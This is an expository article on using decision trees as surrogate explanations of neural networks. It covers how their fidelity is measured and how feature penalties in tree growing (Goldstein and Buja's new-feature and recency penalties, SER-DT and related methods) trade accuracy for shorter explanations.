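# Decision trees with penalties on new features as explanations of neural networks

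## What is a surrogate tree, and what would make it faithful?

A surrogate tree is a decision tree fitted to the outputs of a more complicated model and used to explain that model. The model is often a neural network, with thousands or billions of parameters that give a reader little idea of why an input leads to a particular output. Researchers have extracted trees from networks since at least 1995, when Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik described an algorithm called TREPAN. A surrogate that matches a model closely often grows too complex to read. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes this trade-off for surrogates in general. In 2013 Alex Goldstein and Andreas Buja proposed growing trees with a penalty on each new feature added to a branch, which shortens the individual explanations. They tested the penalty on ordinary data, not on the outputs of networks, so its value for explaining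 networks depends partly on argument and partly on what one means by a faithful explanation.

### Networks and trees

A network is a function f that takes a list of features x, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns an output f(x). The output may be a class ("will repay") or a number (a price). The network computes weighted sums of the features, passes each sum through a simple non-linear function and feeds the results into further weighted sums. Training sets the weights. Even a small network with eight features and one layer of 128 units has more than a thousand weights, with no description of what each one does.

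A decision tree is a function too, but one made of yes-or-no tests. Each test usually compares a single feature with a threshold. An input starts at the top, the root, and follows the answers down to a leaf, which holds the output. Here is an invented tree for predicting whether an applicant will repay a loan:

```
Two or more missed payments in the last year?
  yes: will default
  no:  Debt above 40% of income?
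         no:  will repay
         yes: Debt above 60% of income?
                yes: will default
                no:  Five or more years in current job?
                       yes: will repay
                       no:  will default
```

A branch is the sequence of tests from the root to one leaf, and it can be read as a rule. The branch to the last leaf says, "If the applicant missed fewer than two payments last year, owes between 40% and 60% of income, and has held the current job for less than five years, then the applicant will default." That branch has four tests, but two of them concern debt and merge into a range, so a reader has only three features to keep in mind. A branch's explanation size is the number of different features it tests.

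### Fitting a tree to a network

A surrogate tree is a decision tree fitted to a network's outputs instead of the true answers. To make one, one collects a set of inputs, called queries, runs the network on each, and fits a tree to the outputs. This is a form of distillation, which means fitting a simpler model to the outputs of a more complex one. With *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning over tree-based explanations, it takes a few lines of Python to train a network, get its labels for the training inputs, and fit a tree at most three tests deep to those labels. The procedure doesn't require access to the network's internals, which is convenient when a company keeps a model secret or the model is too complicated to follow, two sources of opacity described in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018).

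People want such a tree mostly for practical reasons. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018) lists regulatory compliance, appeals against automated decisions and forensic analysis. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) mentions experts who want to find systematic errors and biases in a model before trusting it. Readers typically assume that features that recur or appear near the top of the tree are important to the model, and that features directly above or below one another interact in the model.

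Hall tried this reading on simulated data with twelve features, only four of which determined the label, and with about 15% of the labels flipped at random. The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up many small trees, rather than a network. The surrogate tree displayed the four real features prominently, as one would hope on data built to have a clear answer. Hall still warns that few theoretical guarantees exist that a surrogate tree truly represents the model, and recommends also reporting how well the tree fits.

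A tree fitted over the whole range of inputs is a global surrogate. A local surrogate imitates the network only near one input. To build a local tree, a user of *ReasonX* generates inputs near the case in question, labels them with the network and fits a tree to them. The explanation then holds only for that case. According to Lakkaraju and Bastani, a global surrogate suits someone validating a model before deployment, and a local one suits someone who reviews every decision.

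*Context-Adaptive Inference* cautions that a global surrogate may smooth away regions where the network behaves differently. A local surrogate may fit badly even near the case it is meant to explain. In the same simulation, Hall fitted local linear models with LIME, a method that gives more weight to sampled inputs the closer they are to the case of interest. For cases with low, medium and high predictions, the local models accounted for 72%, 57% and 40% of the variance in the model's outputs. In the medium case, the model's output was 0.30 and the local surrogate's was 0.47.

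### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which tree and network give the same output. The share depends on which inputs one counts, so the definition needs a distribution D from which the inputs come. For a tree T and a network f,

Fidelity(T, f; D) = P( T(x) = f(x) ), with x drawn from D.

Lakkaraju and Bastani write fidelity as one minus the expected loss between explanation and model, which is the probability that the two agree when each disagreement has a loss of 1 and each agreement a loss of 0. In practice, one estimates it by counting matches on a sample of queries, preferably ones not used to grow the tree. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines the fidelity of a three-level surrogate tree as such a count. When the outputs are numbers, exact matches are unrealistic to expect, so a common substitute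 is R², the proportion of the variance in the network's outputs that the tree accounts for.

Published fidelity figures are not always comparable. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reports fidelity as an F1 score for classifiers, which combines the rates of false alarms and misses, and as mean squared error for numerical outputs. Subhash, Chen and colleagues found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) that papers on explanation often use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.

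Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the true answer. A tree has both an accuracy and a fidelity, and they can come apart completely. In this invented example, a network and two trees predict what four applicants will do:

| Applicant | What happened | Network | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | repay | repay | repay |
| 2 | repaid | default | default | repay |
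| 3 | defaulted | repay | repay | default |
| 4 | defaulted | default | default | default |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Fidelity to the network | | | 100% | 50% |

A bank would rather use tree B to decide on loans, but someone investigating why the network wrongly turned down applicant 2 needs tree A, because tree B doesn't make that error. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, say that tests of explanations should not use the true answers, since a model's wrong outputs need explaining as much as its right ones.

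A tree's accuracy differs from the network's by at most one minus the tree's fidelity, because one can be right and the other wrong only on inputs where they disagree. If a network is 95% accurate and a tree has 90% fidelity to it, the tree's accuracy lies between 85% and 100%. A drop to 85% could still erase the advantage in accuracy that justified using the network.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, a paper for a workshop at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, examined this loss with surrogates that were linear models, not trees. For a network f with numerical output, let g be the linear function that comes closest to f in mean squared error. The linearity score is

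λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

This is a measure of fidelity, the R² of g as an imitation of f. Eshbaugh compared g with the network and with a baseline linear model trained directly on the data. On a synthetic curve, y = x·sin(x) plus noise for x between −4 and 4, the network reached an R² of 0.98 against the true values, while both linear models were near zero. The linearity score was −0.01, as expected, because the curve is symmetric about zero and no sloping line fits it better than a flat one.

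For medical insurance, the network explained 87% of the variance in true costs and the baseline explained 78%. The surrogate explained 92% of the variance in the network's predictions, but only 67% of the variance in true costs. The 8% it missed in the network's predictions is about the size of the network's nine-point lead over the baseline, so even a close imitation could lose that lead.

Falling below the baseline requires a further cause. If the network's errors averaged zero and had no linear relation to the features, least squares would give the same line whether fitted to the network's outputs or to the true costs. The drop to 67% suggests that this network had a systematic error (a constant offset would be enough) or that the training and test samples differed. Eshbaugh mentions several cases in which a surrogate did worse than the baseline, but the reported results include only this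 one. A tree might also have kept some of the curvature that a line cannot represent. Even so, any surrogate with an R² of 0.92 leaves 8% of the variance unaccounted for.

A third dataset, on house prices in California, shows how much the results depend on D. Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of the income range, where the linearity score was about 0.65. The score was nearly the same in the top tenth but only 0.29 in the bottom tenth. The surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle range and better in the top tenth. Its fidelity was almost equal in the two ranges, and the change came from the network predicting prices less accurately in the top tenth.

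### Three claims in one word

People who call a surrogate tree faithful may be claiming any of these:

- The tree gives the same outputs as the network on ordinary inputs.
- The tree gives the same outputs as the network on the inputs that matter, meaning those where a wrong explanation would mislead a decision, such as rare groups, unusual cases and costly errors.
- The tree depends on the same features as the network.

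Most measurements concern ordinary inputs. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations. For surrogates, 34 of them compare the outputs of the surrogate and the model, and three compare the reasons for those outputs. High agreement on ordinary inputs is useful, but it is an average. Rudin objects that an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that the user cannot tell when it is wrong.

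A stricter standard could require the surrogate to agree with the original model on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that meet this standard from those that only score well on a sample. It cites a 2020 method by Thibaut Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer for compiling an ensemble of trees into a single tree with identical outputs. Even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Rudin adds that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary.

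The same formula measures agreement on the inputs that matter if D is restricted to them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are self-employed, and a tree matches the network on 10 of those 50 and on 940 of the other 950. Its fidelity is 95% over all applicants but 20% over the self-employed. This tree lacks what Subhash and colleagues call homogeneity, which is equal quality of explanation across subgroups. They also recommend reporting separate rates for false positives and false negatives when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise propose grading faithfulness by region of the input space, so that an explanation that fails in some regions can still be used in others.

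Even a tree with perfect fidelity may not depend on the same features as the network. A network depends on a feature if changing that feature alone can change the output. Suppose two features always take the same value in the data, and the network uses only one of them. A tree that tests only the other can match the network on every input anyone is likely to draw, but it will name the wrong feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead users in this way, by leaving out a feature that the model relies on and users would object to. A surrogate can also name a feature that the model never receives. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both correlated with race in the available data. A surrogate could imitate this model fairly well with a rule about race, which would wrongly imply that the model uses race.

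A tree can pass on all three counts and still compute its answer differently from the network. For example, a network might have a single unit that adds two features, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" when the sum exceeds 1.5. A tree that tests the first feature and then, if it is 1, the second gives the same output on all four possible inputs and depends on the same two features, but it tests them one at a time instead of adding them. A tree that began with the second feature would match the unit equally well, so a reader can't learn anything about the unit from the order of the tests.

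Jacovi and Goldberg found that much work on explanation assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The example above contradicts this assumption, which they list without judging its merit. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) argues that an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it can suggest hypotheses about how a real-world phenomenon works, but cannot support them without outside evidence.

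## How does CART choose splits, and what does a penalty on new features change?

Different trees can imitate the same network equally well, so the explanation a reader gets depends partly on the algorithm that grows the tree. The standard algorithm is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published in 1984. CART chooses each split by how well it separates the outputs and ignores how many features a branch uses. Goldstein and Buja (2013), in *Penalized Split Criteria for Interpretable Trees*, keep the algorithm but subtract a penalty from the score of any split that adds a new feature to the branch.

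### How CART grows a tree

CART begins with all the training inputs in one node, the root, and looks for the best way to divide them in two. A candidate split is a feature and a threshold, such as debt and 40% of income. Inputs at or below the threshold go to one child node and the rest to the other. Moving a threshold changes the split only when it passes a value in the data, so a node with n inputs has at most n − 1 distinct splits per numerical feature, and CART can try them all.

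To compare the candidates, CART needs a measure of impurity, meaning how mixed the outputs in a node are. For classes the usual measure is the Gini index,

Gini = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the node's inputs that belong to class i. This is the probability that two inputs drawn at random from the node, with replacement, belong to different classes. It is 0 in a pure node and 0.5 in a node with two equally common classes. For numerical outputs, the impurity is the variance.

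The gain of a split is the node's impurity minus the average impurity of its children, where each child counts in proportion to its number of inputs:

gain = I(node) − [ (n_left / n) · I(left) + (n_right / n) · I(right) ].

Goldstein and Buja give the example of a node with 70 inputs of class A and 30 of class B, and two ways to split it:

| | Left child | Right child | Misclassified | Gini gain |
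|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 1 | 45 A, 0 B | 25 A, 30 B | 25% | 0.147 |
| Split 2 | 60 A, 15 B | 10 A, 15 B | 25% | 0.060 |

The node starts with a Gini index of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Split 1 gives a pure left child and a right child with an index of 0.496. The right child holds 55% of the inputs, so the weighted average is 0.273 and the gain is 0.147. Split 2 gives children with indices of 0.32 and 0.48, a weighted average of 0.36 and a gain of 0.060. If each child predicts its more common class, both splits get 25 inputs wrong, so their error rates are equal. Split 1 is still the better start because 45 inputs need no further tests. CART grows trees with the Gini index rather than the error rate because the index captures this difference.

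CART then repeats the search inside each child, using only the inputs that reached it. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the split with the largest immediate gain and never revises it. According to *Decision Trees*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, finding the best possible tree is NP-complete under several definitions of "best", so practical algorithms use greedy search, though it fails badly on some functions. A branch ends when its outputs are all the same, when no split brings any gain, or when it reaches a limit on depth or on the number of inputs in a node. The leaf then predicts the most common class or the average output of its inputs.

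Trees grown this way tend to be too large, and CART prunes them afterwards. For a tree T with |T| leaves and error R(T), pruning looks for the subtree that minimises

R(T) + α|T|,

where the user sets α. In the example, either split lowers the error from 30% to 25% and adds one leaf, so if the tree consisted of that split alone, pruning would remove it for any α above 0.05. Pruning charges the same amount for every leaf, whether its branch tests one feature or six. Goldstein and Buja leave pruning alone and change the choice of splits.

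### The new-feature penalty

At each node, Goldstein and Buja choose the split s with the largest value of

gain(s) − penalty(s),

where the penalty depends on the features that the branch has already tested. Their new-feature penalty is a constant k if the split's feature is new to the branch, and 0 if the branch has used it before.

In this formula, Goldstein and Buja divide each gain by the impurity of the node, because variance depends on units. Without the division, recording house prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars would multiply every gain by a million, and a k that suited the old units would become negligible. The division does not change the ranking of the candidates at a node, because they all share the same denominator. It puts every gain between 0 and 1, so k can also lie between 0 and 1.

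In the example, the gains become 0.147/0.42 = 0.35 for split 1 and 0.060/0.42 = 0.14 for split 2. Suppose the branch has already tested debt, which split 2 tests again, while split 1 tests years in the current job for the first time. With k = 0.1, split 1 scores 0.25 and CART still chooses it, but with k = 0.25 it scores 0.10 and CART chooses split 2. The choice changes at about k = 0.21, the difference between the two gains. If both features were new to the branch, k would be subtracted from both gains and CART would still choose split 1.

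The penalty can also end a branch, because not splitting is an option and scores 0. If a node's only useful splits involve new features and none gains more than k, the node becomes a leaf. Read literally, this rule also applies at the root, where every feature is new. But in one of Goldstein and Buja's experiments, k averaged 0.99 and the trees still predicted almost as well as unpenalised ones. A tree with no splits could not have done that, so their software presumably exempts the root.

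Dividing the gain by the node's own impurity makes it easier to split off small groups. In a node with 98 inputs of class A and 2 of class B, a split on a new feature that isolates the 2 class B inputs lowers the Gini index from 0.039 to 0. The scaled gain is 1, so the split is allowed for any k below 1. Dividing by the impurity of a 70/30 root instead would give a gain of only 0.09, and k = 0.1 would block the split. *itree*, Goldstein's package for the statistical language R, can do either. For penalised trees, its manual page *itree.control* recommends the default, dividing by the impurity of the node being split. The stopping rule is a greater obstacle for small groups. Goldstein and Buja require each leaf to hold at least 5% of the data, so a group that makes up 2% of the inputs cannot have its own leaf, whatever the penalty.

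The effect of a given k depends on the impurity measure. With entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, the scaled gains in the example are 0.38 and 0.11, and the choice changes at k = 0.27 instead of 0.21. Goldstein and Buja also combine the penalty with a criterion that Buja and Yung-Seop Lee proposed in 2001, which judges a split only by its purer child. This criterion suits someone who wants one clean rule and doesn't mind what happens to the remaining inputs. In the example, it gives split 1 a gain of 1, because the left child is pure, and split 2 a gain of 0.24, so k must exceed 0.76 to reverse the choice.

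### The recency penalty

Goldstein and Buja found that trees with the new-feature penalty could still be hard to read. In a tree predicting median house prices by district from the Boston Housing data, one branch tested the average number of rooms, then the share of residents classed as lower status, then rooms again. This alternation makes it hard to see a simple trend in either feature. Their second penalty is therefore larger for splits that switch away from a feature the branch has used recently.

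Suppose a branch has made d tests, on features s₀, s₁, …, s_(d−1), starting from the root. The recency penalty for a further split on feature s is

penalty(s) = Σ k(1 − k)^(d−1−j), summed over every j from 0 to d − 1 for which s differs from sⱼ.

Each earlier test on a different feature adds to the penalty, and the latest test adds the most. At the root, the penalty is zero. For k = 0.5 and a branch that has tested rooms, status and rooms, it works out as follows:

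| Earlier test | Next split on rooms | Next split on status | Next split on a new feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms (first) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Status | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Rooms (latest) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Penalty | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.875 |

Even another split on rooms incurs a penalty of 0.25, because the branch has since tested status. A split avoids the penalty only if its feature is the only one the branch has used so far.

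The depth-based penalty for a new feature is 1 − (1 − k)^d, which rises with the depth d of the test (0 at the root). With k = 0.15, the penalty is 0.15 at the second test of a branch, 0.28 at the third and 0.39 at the fourth. The new-feature penalty would be 0.15 at each of these tests, so values of k for the two penalties are not comparable.

The order of the tests on a branch does not change the rule for its leaf. "Fewer than six rooms and a low-status share above 15%" describes the same districts whichever test comes first. The recency penalty helps when a reader looks at several leaves together. If part of the tree tests only rooms, its leaves are ordered from few rooms to many, and the reader can see whether the predicted price rises with the number of rooms.

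### Choosing k

A user can grow trees with several values of k and pick the one with the best balance of fit and simplicity. For a more systematic choice, Goldstein and Buja take the largest k that satisfies

L(T_k) ≤ (1 + c) · L(T₀),

where T_k is the tree grown with penalty k, T₀ is the unpenalised tree, and L is the squared error or the misclassification rate on the training data. They usually set c = 0.10. If the unpenalised tree leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, the penalised tree may leave 22%, so R² may fall from 0.80 to 0.78. The loss need not rise steadily with k, because a worse split near the root sometimes leads to better ones below it. One therefore has to try the whole range, and in their experiments Goldstein and Buja tried every hundredth from 0.01 to 0.99.

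For a surrogate tree, the natural loss is how often it disagrees with the network. Suppose an unpenalised tree disagrees on 50 of 1,000 queries, a fidelity of 95%. With c = 0.10, the penalised tree may disagree on up to 55, a fidelity of 94.5%. The rule doesn't restrict which queries those are, so the two trees could err on entirely different ones.

### Why accept a smaller gain?

Goldstein and Buja's main argument for the penalty comes from the inventors of CART, who noted that several splits on different features often give nearly the same gain. They wrote that because the data are noisy, the choice between such splits is "almost random". If so, one might as well choose the split that is easiest to explain.

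*Feature Selection via Regularized Trees* (Deng and Runger, 2012) gives an example of an exact tie between features. In its two-class data, a first split on X₂ leaves a group that a split on either X₁ or X₂ would separate perfectly. CART may pick X₁ and so use two features when X₂ alone is enough. Any positive k makes it pick X₂. Whole trees with different rules and sizes can also have similar scores, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) gives examples from several datasets.

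The argument is convincing when k is small, but on the Boston Housing data the rule with c = 0.10 gave k = 0.27. With that penalty, the tree can split on a familiar feature even if it removes 26 percentage points less of the node's impurity than a new one, which is too large a gap to be a near tie. The justification for such a penalty has to be that the choice of k limits the loss of the finished tree.

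The argument is also weaker when the tree imitates a network, because much of the noise disappears. A network normally gives the same output for the same input, and one can query it as often as resources allow. With more queries, many splits that look tied in a small sample would turn out to differ. Ties between strongly correlated features would remain as long as the queries preserve the correlation. In those cases, the penalty favours the feature that keeps the explanation short, which may not be the one the network uses.

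### Yes-or-no features

The penalties work by encouraging a branch to split again on a feature it has already used. A second split on a yes-or-no feature, however, has zero gain. Once a branch has tested whether an applicant is self-employed, everyone in the node has the same answer, so a second test would send them all to the same side.

If all the features are of this kind, every useful split is on a new feature and has the same penalty k. The penalty then doesn't affect which feature CART chooses and only sets a minimum gain, below which the branch ends. The recency penalty also becomes a minimum gain, which rises with depth as 1 − (1 − k)^d. The trees still get shorter, but a stricter stopping rule would also shorten CART's trees.

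When the data has both numerical and yes-or-no features, the penalty favours the numerical ones. A branch is penalised only the first time it tests income, and can then test it again at other thresholds. A yes-or-no feature is useful only once per branch, and each new one adds a penalty of k. Categorical features such as occupation are also penalised more heavily, because software often converts them into many yes-or-no features, one for each value. A branch that rules out three occupations is then penalised three times, although a reader would think of occupation as one feature. Counting features as they were before the conversion would penalise occupation only once.

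### Explanation size

Goldstein and Buja describe the benefit of their penalties informally. *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) named the number of different features on a branch "explanation size" and extended the measure to whole trees. A tree's worst-case explanation size is the largest among its leaves, and the average weights each leaf by the total weight of the inputs that reach it. If 60% of applicants follow a branch that uses one feature and the rest follow branches that use three, the average is 1.8 and the worst case is 3. Souza and colleagues knew of no earlier trees optimised for explanation size, though Goldstein and Buja had pursued much the same goal nine years before.

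Explanation size doesn't depend on thresholds, so a range counts once. In *Shallow decision trees for explainable k-means clustering*, Laber, Murtinho and Oliveira (2021) instead count the conditions that remain after removing redundant ones, so a range counts as two. For example, if a branch requires x₁ > 30, x₂ ≤ 20 and x₁ > 70, the first condition follows from the third, so two remain.

A branch may also test features that its conclusion doesn't need, as *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) notes. In the loan tree from the previous section, one branch predicts default for applicants with fewer than two missed payments and debt above 60% of income, so its explanation size is 2. But the tree also predicts default for everyone with two or more missed payments, so debt above 60% is enough to guarantee the prediction. Explanation size measures how long the branch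 is to read, so it can overstate how much information the prediction requires.

### SER-DT

Souza and colleagues also designed an algorithm, SER-DT (for "short explainable rules"), that comes with mathematical guarantees on explanation size. For a set of inputs, it counts the pairs of inputs with different classes and multiplies the count by the total weight of the set. With weights of 1, the node with 70 A and 30 B has 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs and a weight of 100, which gives a score of 210,000. The algorithm treats each node as follows:

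1. If all the inputs have the same class, it makes a leaf.
2. Otherwise it looks for tests that leave neither child with more than half of the node's score. If there are any, it may use whichever it likes.
3. If there are none, it picks a feature and a value t, and uses two tests on that feature to separate the inputs below t, equal to t and above t. It chooses them so that the two outer groups each have at most half the score, and the largest group of inputs sharing one value has as low a score as possible.

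It then repeats the procedure in each new node. In the example, the larger child score is 41,250 for split 1 and 67,500 for split 2. Both are below 105,000, so step 2 allows either split.

Souza and colleagues build a preference for familiar features into this choice. For each allowed test, they calculate the average Gini index of the children and, if the branch has already used the feature, multiply it by a factor F between 0 and 1. The tree uses the test with the lowest score. If only split 2 reuses a feature, it scores 0.36F and split 1 scores 0.273, so the tree uses split 2 only when F is below 0.76. Souza and colleagues recommend values between 0.95 and 0.99 and used 0.97 in their main comparison. The tree would still use split 1 at any of these values.

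One can convert F into the terms of Goldstein and Buja's penalty. Let g be the scaled gain of the split on the familiar feature. That split beats a split on a new feature if the new feature's advantage in scaled gain is less than

(1 − F)(1 − g).

For F = 0.97, this is never more than 0.03, so SER-DT favours familiar features only in near ties, where the argument about random choices is most plausible. Unlike k, F cannot end a branch by itself, because a test on a new feature remains available as long as it lowers the Gini index.

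### What the guarantees promise

A tree with a small explanation size might have to be very deep, since it has to make do with few features and test them over and over. Souza and colleagues prove that this need not happen. For any set of n inputs, there is a tree that has the smallest possible worst-case explanation size and a depth of at most

2 · d* + log₂ n,

where d* is the smallest depth of any tree that classifies all the inputs correctly. For 1,024 inputs and d* = 6, that is at most 22 tests. A similar bound holds for the averages.

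The proof starts with trees that have a separate child for every value of a feature. No branch in such a tree needs to test a feature twice, because one test reveals its exact value. Depth and explanation size are therefore equal, and a single tree can minimise both. Souza and colleagues then replace each many-way test with a series of threshold tests on the same feature, which adds depth but no new features. They arrange the thresholds so that common values need few tests. A child that receives a share q of the node's inputs is at most ⌈log₂(1/q)⌉ + 1 tests below the node. Along a branch, the terms log₂(1/q) add up to at most log₂ n. Rounding up and the extra test add at most 2 for each many-way test, which gives the bound.

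Souza and colleagues show that some trade-off is unavoidable by constructing datasets on which every tree is either much deeper than necessary or tests many more features than necessary. In these datasets, one numerical feature takes a different value for every input, so it is sufficient by itself, but only with many thresholds. Other yes-or-no features sort the inputs quickly, but each adds to the explanation size.

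The theorem about the deep but sparse tree shows only that such a tree exists, because the construction starts from an optimal many-way tree that nobody knows how to find efficiently. Souza and colleagues prove a weaker result for SER-DT itself, which is that the depth and explanation size of its trees are within a factor of O(log n) of the smallest possible, both on average and in the worst case. No efficient algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor unless P = NP.

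This guarantee has limited practical meaning. For 1,024 inputs, log₂ n is 10, so if two features would suffice, the bound allows 20 features, or more or fewer depending on the constant. The guarantee follows from the halving of scores in step 2 and the special splits in step 3, and it holds for any choice among the allowed tests. It therefore doesn't depend on the factor F, and it holds even when F = 1, which gives no preference to familiar features. The theorem also concerns trees that classify every training input correctly, whereas Souza and colleagues stopped at a depth of six in their main experiments.

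A tree can classify every training input correctly only if identical inputs never have different labels. The outputs of a deterministic network always meet this assumption, though ordinary data often don't. So in principle, SER-DT could reproduce a network's outputs on any finite set of queries, with a bound on the explanation size. The bound would not guarantee that the tree matches the network on inputs outside that set.

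A user could also give a high weight to the inputs of one class, or of a group of people whose cases matter most, to favor shorter explanations for those inputs. Being shorter would not by itself make these explanations more faithful.

### Penalties over a whole tree

Other methods count features over a whole tree or a collection of trees. Deng and Runger keep a list of every feature the model has used so far and multiply the gain of any feature not on the list by a number λ between 0 and 1 (0.5 in their experiments). Their aim is feature selection, which means finding a small set of features that is sufficient for prediction.

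Penalizing new features on each branch can give quite a different tree from penalizing them across the whole tree. Suppose the left half of a tree tests only debt and years in job, and the right half tests only income and savings. No explanation involves more than two features, as a per-branch penalty encourages, but the tree as a whole uses four. A whole-tree penalty would favor reusing debt and years in job in the right half, but it permits long explanations, because once the tree has used five features, a branch can test all five with no further penalty. The number of features on the branch is what matters to an applicant who wants to know the reasons for one decision, while an auditor who has to check every feature in the model may care more about the total.

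The result also depends on the order in which nodes are split. Deng and Runger's algorithm completes the subtree below one child before it starts on the next, and it keeps a single list of the features used so far. The features that the right subtree can use without a penalty therefore depend on which ones the left subtree used. In a forest, the list carries over from tree to tree. *Gene selection with guided regularized random forest* (2012) gives an example in which the first tree puts three features on the list and the second adds only one more. *Generalizing Gain Penalization for Feature Selection in Tree-based Models* (2020) reports that earlier penalties of this kind were often too weak, especially when features were correlated.

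The idea of favouring features already used on a branch predates Goldstein and Buja's paper. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) multiplies the gain of such features by a number κ greater than 1 to avoid false signs of interaction. When two features are correlated, a tree may test both on one branch even though only one affects the outcome, and a reader may conclude that the effect of one depends on the other. The 2008 paper recommends the largest κ that does not worsen predictions on held-out data or in cross-validation. This standard is stricter than Goldstein and Buja's, which allows a 10% increase in loss on the training data.

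Applied to the node with 70 A and 30 B, with the Gini index throughout and split 2 on the familiar feature, the four rules compare like this:

| Method | Where it counts features | Adjustment | Split 2 wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Buja, new-feature penalty | branch | subtract k from the scaled gain of a new feature | k > 0.21 |
| *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* | branch | multiply the gain of a familiar feature by κ | κ > 2.45 |
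| Souza and colleagues | branch | multiply the remaining impurity of a familiar feature by F | F < 0.76 |
| Deng and Runger | tree or forest | multiply the gain of a new feature by λ | λ < 0.41 |

Multiplying a gain by a positive number never reduces it to zero, so with κ or a positive λ a branch can keep adding new features as long as they bring any gain. Subtracting k sets a minimum gain that a new feature must bring.

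Another approach is to grow the trees as usual and count features afterwards. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) selects rules from a collection of finished trees under a budget, and one option counts each rule against the budget by the number of different features on its path. That option produced models with fewer features in total than counting every rule equally. This approach can only choose among branches the trees already contain, whereas a penalty during growth can produce branches that CART would not.

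## What do the penalties cost, and are the resulting trees easier to read?

The penalties sometimes lead the algorithm to choose a split with less than the largest gain, so a penalised tree usually fits the training data a little worse than CART's tree. Goldstein and Buja measured the effect on new data with ten regression and ten classification datasets. The error usually rose by a few percent at most, with one large exception. They illustrated the improvement in readability with individual trees but did not measure it. Studies of how people read trees have not settled how much having fewer features helps.

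### The Boston Housing trees

For the Boston Housing data, Goldstein and Buja show these trees, all grown with CART's usual criterion:

| Penalty | k | R² on the training data | Leaves | Most features on a branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 16 | 5 |
| New-feature | 0.27 | 0.79 | 15 | 3 |
| New-feature | 0.40 | 0.67 | 15 | 2 |
| Recency | 0.15 | 0.77 | 7 | 2 |

With k = 0.27, the value the selection rule gives, the new-feature penalty lowers R² by one hundredth and removes two features from the longest explanations, but hardly shrinks the tree. Raising k to 0.40 removes one more feature from the longest explanations but lowers R² to 0.67.

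The recency penalty does better here. It also reduces the tree to two features, keeps R² at 0.77 and needs fewer than half as many leaves. Two sentences can describe the whole tree. In districts with large homes, prices rise with the number of rooms. Elsewhere, they fall as the share of lower-status residents rises.

### Error on new data

Goldstein and Buja estimated the error on new data using 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset. A bootstrap sample has as many observations as the original data but is drawn with replacement, so it leaves out about 37% of the original observations. They grew a tree on each sample, chose k by their usual rule with c = 0.10, and measured the tree's error on the observations left out.

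With CART's usual criterion, neither penalty raised the squared error by more than 5.0% on any of the regression datasets. The average increase was a little over 2% for each penalty. On the Boston data, the new-feature penalty raised the error by 1.5%, lowering R² from 0.73 to about 0.726. It raised the error most on the abalone data, where R² fell from 0.46 to about 0.43.

These figures don't show how well the trees in Goldstein and Buja's illustrations would predict new data, because those trees often used a different value of k. For the new-feature penalty on the Boston data, k averaged 0.08 over the bootstrap samples but was 0.27 in the illustrated tree. For one of their trees predicting diabetes among Pima Indian patients, the average was 0.07 and the illustrated tree used 0.63.

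Goldstein and Buja repeated the tests with the one-sided criteria of Buja and Lee, which score a split by only one of its children. They report that only one of the 80 combinations of penalty, criterion and regression dataset raised the error by more than 10%, and their tables show the same. In that case, the error rose 11.3% on the Boston data, with the new-feature penalty and a criterion for finding the group with the lowest average.

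Goldstein and Buja also report only one increase above 10% for classification, but the tables appear to contain a second. On the waveform dataset, the recency penalty raised the misclassification rate from 0.40 to 0.45 under one of the one-sided criteria. That is an increase of about 12%, though the rates are rounded to two decimals and the true increase could be slightly under 10%. They add that the error fell in many cases. In the rounded rates, it fell in 12 of 90 comparisons, and 11 of those used the criterion that selects for a high share of one chosen class. With CART's usual criterion, it fell in one of 20 comparisons.

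Accuracy fell much more in the case that Goldstein and Buja do count as an exception. On a digit recognition dataset, with CART's usual criterion, the recency penalty raised the misclassification rate from 0.31 to 0.55, while the new-feature penalty raised it only to 0.34. For both penalties, k averaged 0.01, the smallest value they tried.

Their selection rule limits the loss on the training data to 10%, so an increase of 77% on new data is surprising. They do not explain it. Perhaps even k = 0.01 broke the limit. They did not try k = 0, so the rule would then have had no acceptable value to choose, and the software may have used 0.01 anyway. Including k = 0 would prevent this, because the rule could always choose the unpenalised tree.

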